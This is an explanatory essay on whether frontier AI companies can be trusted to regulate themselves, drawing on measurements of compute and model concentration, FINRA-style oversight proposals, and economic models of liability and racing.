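# Large companies' dominance of AI development and their record on preventing harm from technology

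## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A few companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. These systems write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities can help someone break into a network or plan a biological attack. Governments have begun to pass laws to address these risks, but most efforts to manage them are still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Preventing harm therefore depends a good deal on whether the companies keep promises they wrote themselves.

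A common argument holds that self-regulation by frontier AI companies can't be relied on to prevent harm, given who the companies are and how similar firms have behaved before. The argument may well be right, but it is much stronger on some readings of "frontier", "self-regulation" and especially "relied on" than on others.

### Frontier AI and what it takes to build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the term is also used for the companies that develop them. A model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems similarly, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems.

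Other sources define frontier AI differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes leading models in specialised fields, and robots and software agents built on such models, and sets no numerical threshold. An earlier proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), tied the term to dangerous capabilities sufficient to cause severe harm. That definition keeps regulation close to its purpose, but someone must judge whether a model is likely to be dangerous before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. Lawmakers have tended to prefer a measurable threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training. Schuett and colleagues note that this number is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

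Compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and it accounts for much of the expense of frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, including data and skilled staff, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The legal researcher Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, writes of billions for compute alone. Hyperscalers are the few companies that own very large numbers of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Developers without data centres have to rent capacity, so frontier AI involves more companies than those named as the models' developers.

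Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds, anyone can download and run, though some licences allow only research use. Bengio and colleagues credit these models with real benefits for researchers and for businesses with little money. They also point out that a developer cannot recall such a model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring. Open weights complicate the question because they spread capability beyond the companies that could afford to create it, and because a company cannot keep some promises, such as withdrawing a dangerous model, once other people hold copies.

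### Promises and warnings

The promises mostly take the form of safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These usually follow an "if-then" structure. For instance, if a model turns out to give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the company will not release it without stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a document in 2025.

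Foreseeable harm is harm that people inside or outside the firm had credibly warned of before it happened, which is narrower than harm that somebody could have imagined. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was hacked. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the hacking. If the report is accurate and the concerns were about that sort of failure, the harm was foreseeable in this sense. The warning must be credible because large firms hear many warnings that come to nothing, and after an accident one can usually find someone who predicted it.

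The harm from a firm's technology often falls on people other than the firm and its customers. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. Because others bear it, it doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. For example, if criminals use an AI model to lock a hospital's records, the hospital usually pays for the damage rather than the model's developer.

### Four ways to set the rules

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. What happens next depends on who wrote the rule for that situation and who can punish the developer for breaking it.

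A company that sets its own rules consults its safety framework and decides. No outsider has to agree that it set the right limit or that a model has exceeded it, and the company can change the limit. Anthropic made a similar change when it dropped a safety guarantee for new releases. Thomas quotes its explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Joint voluntary commitments are public promises that several companies make together, with no legal penalty for breaking them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, frontier developers promised to assess their models for safety and to set capability thresholds. The newest example is the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, ten principles whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026),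 says it is unclear whether they bind anyone. The pledge that six companies made at the White House in September 2026 is also a voluntary commitment, since Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. In the pathogen case, a joint promise gives the developer some assurance that its rivals would also hold back, and gives the rivals grounds to complain if the developer does not, but it places no obligation on companies that never signed.

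Schuett and colleagues class both arrangements as self-regulation, in which an industry or company writes, monitors and enforces its own rules of conduct.

Despite its name, a supervised self-regulatory organisation is an industry body with compulsory membership and rules that a government agency must approve. The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees more than 3,000 securities brokers in the United States. Thomas describes how it works. Brokers cannot trade without joining, and their fees fund a budget of $1.3 billion. FINRA writes the rules, inspects its members, and can fine them or permanently bar them from the business. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it, and finally to a federal court. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to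 reverse them. Thomas adds in a second essay, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), that FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A similar body for AI could suspend the pathogen model and fine its developer with the force of law.

No such body exists for AI. Supporters of the idea include Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which places the model between free markets and direct regulation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the three companies' planned body as modelled on FINRA, but they intend to launch it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Without a statute, no developer would have to join and no agency could overrule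 the body, so it would be a joint voluntary commitment with a permanent organisation.

The remaining arrangement is direct law, in which the state writes the rules and enforces them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Liability law belongs here too, although a court orders a firm to pay only after the firm has caused damage. Actual regimes mix these types. Thomas points out that even the AI Act leaves technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants.

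### The argument in three steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. A few commercial firms make frontier AI.
2. Such firms have often failed to prevent harms they were warned of.
3. So their self-regulation cannot be relied on.

The claim about who makes frontier AI is partly true by definition. If "frontier" means the handful of most capable models, only a handful of developers can be there at any time, as Schuett and colleagues observe. The claim is informative only if the same firms stay well ahead of everyone else from year to year, and if they are commercial in a sense that affects their decisions. Industry produced 91.6% of notable models in 2025, by the count in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but this doesn't show that a few firms lead, because a thousand small firms could produce the same share. Whether a few firms stay ahead also affects the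 remedy. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that if frontier models came within reach of millions of people, policy might have to concentrate on how people use them. The promises of a few developers would then matter less, whether or not they kept them.

A case supports the claim about past failures only if a credible warning reached someone with the power to act and the firm had a way to prevent the harm. Showing that firms "often" fail also requires knowing the rate of failure, which a list of known cases cannot give. Disasters lead to lawsuits and inquiries, while a firm that heeds a warning and quietly changes its product leaves almost no trace. Known cases therefore tend to overstate how frequently firms fail. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases or firms studied are not typical of the rest. A long list of failures can still prove that firms are capable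 of ignoring good warnings, and it can sometimes show how they came to do so.

"Such firms" is also imprecise. Google, Meta and Microsoft are established technology companies that also develop AI, so their own past conduct is direct evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI are much younger, so most of the historical evidence applies to them by analogy.

Suppose both claims hold. The conclusion still does not follow automatically, for two reasons.

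AI companies may differ from the firms in the historical record. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly asked for regulation, which is not how an industry in denial usually behaves. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. That looks like a firm acting on a warning. But what has to differ is the companies' situation, and good intentions may not change that very much. Thomas argues that a developer which spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who pay for its compute. If he is right, sincere executives would end up cutting corners too, only with more regret. A call for regulation is then evidence of sincerity and, at the same time, an admission that voluntary restraint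 is not enough. (It could also be a bid by established firms for rules that suit them.)

The other reason is that government regulation may be worse than unreliable self-regulation if the regulator understands the technology poorly or has been captured, meaning that it has come to serve the firms it oversees. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Government action has already gone badly in one case. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, then lifted them after informal negotiations. Thomas calls this approach improvised and doubts that even the government thinks it is working. Supervised industry bodies also have critics. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA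 for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites the newspaper's earlier case for abolishing them as opaque and unaccountable, but concludes that one may suit AI.

The comparison depends on the kind of law. Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators have limited expertise and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. They still recommend law, starting with broad principles and close oversight and becoming more specific over time. Their case also assumes that a regulator can judge whether a company's precautions are adequate even when it could not have written detailed rules for them. If regulators can do this, their limited expertise mainly affects how the law should be written. Otherwise, it is a serious objection to the approach.

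The conclusion could also be true regardless of companies' past conduct. Schuett and colleagues give three reasons against relying on self-regulation, and none is about past misconduct. The first is that market incentives push developers to underinvest in safety. The second is that frontier systems impose costs on outsiders, which may be larger than a developer could ever repay. The third is that democratic governments ought to have a say in a technology that may transform society, even if every company keeps its promises.

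### What "relied on" could mean

The weakest reading is that self-regulation is better than nothing. A safety framework that a company follows half the time probably prevents some harm. Voluntary promises would fail this test only if they also caused harm, for example by leading legislators to believe that the problem is under control.

A stronger reading is that self-regulation is enough for ordinary harms, such as a scam or a piece of bad advice, which are each limited and which someone can notice and put right. A company can fail fairly often to prevent these harms and still do an acceptable job overall, provided that complaints reach it and it corrects its mistakes. Courts and newspapers help with both, so the outcome does not depend on the company's rules alone.

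The most demanding reading is that self-regulation suffices for catastrophic harms, meaning those that are widespread and very hard to reverse. Correction after the fact does little against such harms. A developer that could not pay for the damage has little reason to fear a lawsuit over it, which is why Thomas argues for action before release. Where one breach could be enough to cause a catastrophe, the least careful developer also matters more than the average one. As an invented example, suppose each of ten developers has a 95% chance of keeping its most important safety promise in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep it is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Each developer would look reliable when judged alone, but in about four years out of ten at least one would break its promise. Not every broken promise would lead to a catastrophe.

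Much of the disagreement over self-regulation seems to come from people interpreting the question differently. Someone who points to a useful safety framework may be right that self-regulation is better than nothing, and someone who points to a broken promise may also be right that it can't be relied on to prevent a catastrophe.

The relevant evidence consists of measurements of who makes frontier AI, economic models of why firms prevent too little harm, histories of earlier industries, court records and official inquiries, statistical studies of industry self-regulation, audits of AI companies' promises, records of AI incidents, and observations of what companies do once a law applies to them.

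## Measurements of who makes frontier AI

Researchers have measured the frontier AI industry by its models, chips, spending and revenue. The industry is concentrated in a small group of companies by every measure, but which companies are in the group depends on the measure. For example, Microsoft and Amazon own more compute than OpenAI uses, but neither is among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists as producers of notable models in 2025.

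### Models

Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%). Companies and universities jointly produced five, universities alone one, and other organisations two. Stanford HAI takes these numbers from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and companies. The United States had 50 of the models, China 30 and South Korea five.

Epoch AI's researchers choose notable models by hand, so the count covers a curated sample. A model can qualify because it improved on the state of the art, has historical importance or attracted many citations. A flagship that cost hundreds of millions of dollars has the same weight as a small specialised model. The count also favours companies that release often. OpenAI had 19 models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven, but this doesn't mean that Alibaba was ahead of Anthropic. Each model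 is credited to countries through its authors' institutions, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice.

Training compute is a better guide to which models are large. In December 2026 Our World in Data, a publisher of research data based in Oxford, reported that the seven notable models with the highest training compute all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. The largest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took an estimated 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 94 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. When a developer doesn't publish the number, Epoch AI tries to estimate it from the hardware and how the developer used it, or from the model's design and training data. About half of the notable models still have no figure. Many of these are the newest leading models, whose developers disclose less than they used to. Anthropic may be absent from the top seven only because of this missing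 data.

### Who owns the chips

Chip ownership better indicates who could build the next frontier model. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the number for the H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. A TPUv7, one of the AI chips Google designs for itself, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of those. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total.

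No public register shows who owns which chips, so Epoch AI estimates it. It first works out total sales from the chip makers' revenue and average prices. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, usually about half, and financial analysts have estimated how much each of them bought. Microsoft seems to account for about 21%. Epoch AI then compares these shares with the companies' reported capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% in 2024. The same share in 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a falling part of Meta's spending during a rush to build AI data centres, so Epoch AI raised the estimate to about 13%. It also allows for hyperscalers' discounts of 5–10%, which get them a few percent more chips per dollar. Custom chips are easier to attribute, because through 2025 Google and Amazon kept ownership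 of theirs and only rented out capacity.

The result is fairly uncertain. Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, and the middle 90% of the results for Google's TPUs range from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The conversion to H100-equivalents ignores differences in memory and software, and sales figures include chips not yet installed in data centres. The Chinese share also leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. At the top of that range, Chinese companies would own about 13% of the total. Epoch AI's newsletter gave the five hyperscalers' share as "about two-thirds", up from about 60%, so the rise is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

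The rise may not last. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, and Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs directly instead of renting them from Google.

Governments and universities have become minor owners of AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that companies had rapidly increased their share of total performance at the expense of both. The study also found that about 75% of that performance was in the United States and 15% in China. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, customs records show a similar split for chips, with 72% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

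### An index of concentration

Competition regulators often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>

Each s is one firm's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 100<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one giant and many small firms scores higher than one with the same number of equal firms. Under the US competition agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

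The table applies the index to Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip ownership at the end of 2025, rounded. The world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, the figure that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives for chips sold. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is probably the largest owner after the hyperscalers.

| Owner | Compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share (%) | Share squared |
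|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25.0 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5 | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5 | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Sum of listed owners | 15.7 | 78.5 | 1,270 |

The remaining 21.5% belongs to Chinese companies and to owners that Epoch AI doesn't list separately. If they are all tiny, the index stays at about 1,270. If CoreWeave is the sixth-largest owner, none of them can hold more than 4.3%. Five owners of that size would account for the whole remainder and raise the index to about 1,360. Without that limit, the index could reach about 1,730 if one company owned the whole remainder. Error in the estimate for Google's TPUs changes the result by less than 100 points either way.

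AI compute is moderately concentrated, about as much as a market with seven or eight equal owners. That may be less concentrated than "five companies own 71%" suggests. But these figures measure ownership, and a start-up that wants to rent chips has fewer sellers to choose from than the table implies, because Meta has no cloud division and Google uses much of its compute itself.

Concentration is much higher further up the supply chain. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. That share alone would add more than 3,600 points to a concentration index for chip designers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and these chips now bring in around a third of its revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia, to produce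 less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 (*Geopolitics of AI*).

### What it costs to keep up

The five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier, according to *Chart* (Chen, 2026). Nvidia received about 27% of this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that hyperscalers would spend $770 billion in 2026 as a whole and over $1 trillion in 2027. These totals include things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the companies don't publish a breakdown. The effect is still visible in national accounts. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) calculates that US business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of national output in the third quarter, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024.

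The labs' own spending has grown even faster. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A newcomer could perhaps train one good model for much less, but it would have trouble running as many experiments or serving as many customers.

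### Who uses the compute

Companies that own chips may rent them to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for advertising, search and content recommendations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates five leading developers' use of chips for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX.

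| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert capacity into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips resembles Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar result, 1.64 million. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest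 in that number, which does not fit well with reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute. The estimates for Google and Meta depend on outsiders' guesses about how each company divides its chips between its AI lab and the rest of its business.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of all the chips sold by then. If installation takes three months, roughly 16 million chips were in operation and the five used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the five used half. Epoch AI thinks the combined share is probably under half. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI systems for other purposes such as biology and video presumably use much of the rest.

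The HHI for these developers depends heavily on how the market is defined. If the five were the entire market, their index would be about 2,220, well above 1,800. However, five equal firms would score 2,000, so most of that result comes from choosing to look at five firms. If the market is all AI compute sold, the same companies contribute only about 210 points. Accurate figures can therefore make frontier AI look like either an oligopoly or a minor customer of a huge industry.

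The labs' share of the world's computing power is probably growing. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock about tripled. In a deliberately naive projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and both their compute and the world's stock keep growing at those rates. The two labs would then have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Limits on chip production would eventually slow such growth, so the projection is more useful for showing that the present share may not last than for predicting future shares.

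### Revenue

Revenue is more lopsided than compute or model quality. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects its current sales rate over a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It exceeded $65 billion by August, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

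Exact market shares would be misleading, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI have counted revenue differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. When Microsoft sold OpenAI's models in the same way, OpenAI counted only the 20% that Microsoft passed on. The same sale could therefore appear five times larger in Anthropic's accounts than in OpenAI's.

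### Ties between cloud companies and labs

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 report by the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. In return for billions of dollars, the cloud companies had obtained equity, shares of revenue, and some rights to consultation or control. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff worried that such deals could make compute and skilled engineers scarcer for other developers and make it expensive for the labs to change clouds. They also noted that the cloud companies could see sensitive technical and business information that their competitors could not. The report did not conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal.

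OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft. It now also rents computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave, and it signed deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Under terms renegotiated in April 2026, Microsoft no longer gives OpenAI a share of the revenue from selling access to OpenAI's models.

Anthropic still relies on Amazon and Google for computing power but has added other suppliers. At the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to be for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In April 2026, Anthropic expanded its contracts with both companies and began renting from CoreWeave. It also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, although xAI makes a competing model. Anthropic gives up an estimated 20–40% of the revenue from sales through other companies' clouds. These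 payments came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of its total revenue.

The FTC staff's concern about switching costs looks less serious for OpenAI and Anthropic now that each has several suppliers, but the staff's concern about access for everyone else may have grown. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI names the two labs as the most likely cause. Suppliers also depend on the labs. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, and Anthropic may use more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Google earns money when Anthropic does well but also loses customers to it.

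"Multinational" is an awkward label for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both fit the ordinary sense of the word, since they have offices and customers on several continents. But unlike Google and Microsoft, they don't own worldwide networks of data centres and have no older business that could carry them through a bad year in AI. "Start-ups that depend on multinationals" was a good description in 2023. As of late 2026 they still depend on other companies' hardware, but a firm that spends $10 billion on infrastructure in three months is no longer a start-up, except in age. The label matters fairly little for an argument about commercial incentives, because either kind of company has investors to satisfy and large bills to pay.

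### Rivals close behind

The lead among frontier models changes hands often. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind took the record from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. With leads this short, no single developer dominates. But there are still few leaders, and all three of these labs either belong to a hyperscaler or rent computing power from one.

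Open-weight models are stronger evidence against the idea that only a few companies can make frontier AI. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the same index. The lag varied by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyberattacks and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot. Cloutier and colleagues judge that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon released those of Ergo in December. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

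A model several months behind the frontier can still have substantial capabilities. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, then built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. If the leading labs withheld a dangerous ability of this kind, and open-weight developers kept their present pace without making the same promise, withholding it would delay its spread by roughly half a year.

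The open-weight developers aren't all small challengers, however. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of compute. Moonshot and Z.ai are much smaller, but they are also commercial firms. Their success weakens the claim that only a few companies can reach or approach the frontier, but it barely affects the claim that companies make frontier AI.

### Concentration and market power

Market power is the ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing many customers. Having few firms in a market makes it more likely but doesn't prove it, since even two firms can compete fiercely if their products are interchangeable. Good evidence would include the labs' profit margins, the prices customers pay over time, and how many customers leave when a rival improves, but the measurements above contain little of this. The 30% rise in chip rental prices could reflect market power among the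 cloud companies, or demand that grew faster than anyone could build data centres.

Even if fierce competition limits what Anthropic or OpenAI can charge, either could still release a model that harms people who never bought it. Concentration indexes can't settle whether developers would be more careful if they had fewer competitors, which is a separate economic question.

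## Economic models of why firms prevent too little harm

Having fewer competitors would make AI developers more careful only if competition makes them careless. Economists have identified other possible causes of carelessness that would remain even if only one company developed frontier AI. They have also described conditions in which firms restrain themselves voluntarily.

### Harm that other people pay for

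A firm interested only in profit buys precautions until the last dollar spent on them saves it a dollar. Suppose an accident would cost a factory's owner $10 million and the neighbours $90 million, and a $2 million device would remove a 10% chance of it. The device is worth $10 million to everyone together but only $1 million to the owner, who therefore doesn't buy it. This can happen even if the owner isn't malicious and judges the danger correctly.

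This externality argument is strongest when the victims are not customers, because customers can stop buying a product once they learn that it hurts them.

A developer doesn't pay for all the harm its product causes, but it doesn't collect all the benefits either, which could make it too cautious. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) showed that the two gaps cancel for a company without competitors when the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does, equals its customers' gain divided by its own profit. Suppose a safe model would bring the company $2 billion and its customers another $6 billion, a ratio of three, while an unsafe one would do $100 billion of damage. If the company had to pay $25 billion of the damage, the ratio for harm would also be three, and its interests would match society's. If it had to pay only $20 billion, it would accept up to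 a 9.1% chance of disaster in a one-off release, although the total benefits justify at most 7.4%.

The usual remedy is to make the firm pay, through a tax or the courts. A tax is difficult here because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the danger, as Choi and colleagues note, citing other recent work. Courts can assess the damage after it happens, but they have a different problem.

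### Firms that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets, because a court can't collect money the firm doesn't have. For example, a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm is an expected cost of $1 billion. A firm worth $20 billion can lose only $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A $500 million programme that removed the risk would leave society $500 million better off, but the firm would be $300 million worse off.

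Let *x* be the cost of the firm's precautions, *p*(*x*) the remaining chance of an accident, *L* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, but a firm that is indifferent to risk and has assets smaller than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. If the harm would be $100 billion and the firm has $20 billion in assets, another $1 million of precautions is worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance of an accident by at least 0.001 percentage points. It is worthwhile for the firm only if the reduction is at least 0.005 percentage points. The firm may also take up an activity that it should avoid altogether. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

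How much care a firm takes also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law expects. Suppose proper care costs the $20 billion firm $150 million and halves the 1% risk. Under strict liability, this care saves the firm only $100 million in expected payments, so the firm doesn't take it. Under negligence, proper care frees the firm from liability and saves it $200 million, so the firm takes it. A negligence rule therefore reduces the problem if courts can determine what proper care is, which is hard for a technology whose safety practices are still new.

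Shavell found that compulsory insurance can make firms more or less careful, depending on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and sets the premium accordingly, the firm takes the right amount of care. If the insurer can't, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take any care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that requiring a minimum level of wealth or insurance can shut out small firms whose activities would have been worthwhile. Other options are direct safety rules, criminal penalties for individuals, and extending liability to richer parties with some control over the firm. For an AI lab, those parties might include the cloud companies that invest in it.

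A $100 billion bill is no longer impossible for the largest AI developers to pay. The five largest cloud operators together spent more than that on property and equipment in a single quarter of 2026. The limit on what a firm can pay therefore matters more for small open-weight developers and labs without a rich parent, though it matters for every developer when the harm is catastrophic. Much of a lab's market value also depends on expected future profits, and that value could disappear after a disaster before victims collected anything. Owners would still have some reason to take care, because they would lose that value.

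### Racing to be first

Competition also makes firms fear that if they are careful, they will lose to a careless rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

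A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Lower safety also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, and with *n* teams its chance of winning is 1/*n*. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A higher *μ* raises it, because capability then matters more than cutting corners.

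The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues at the maximum enmity of 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *μ* = 2 | 5 teams, *μ* = 2 | 2 teams, *μ* = 10 | 5 teams, *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and if everyone can see that the runner-up is close, the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger. But when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five is rarely weak.

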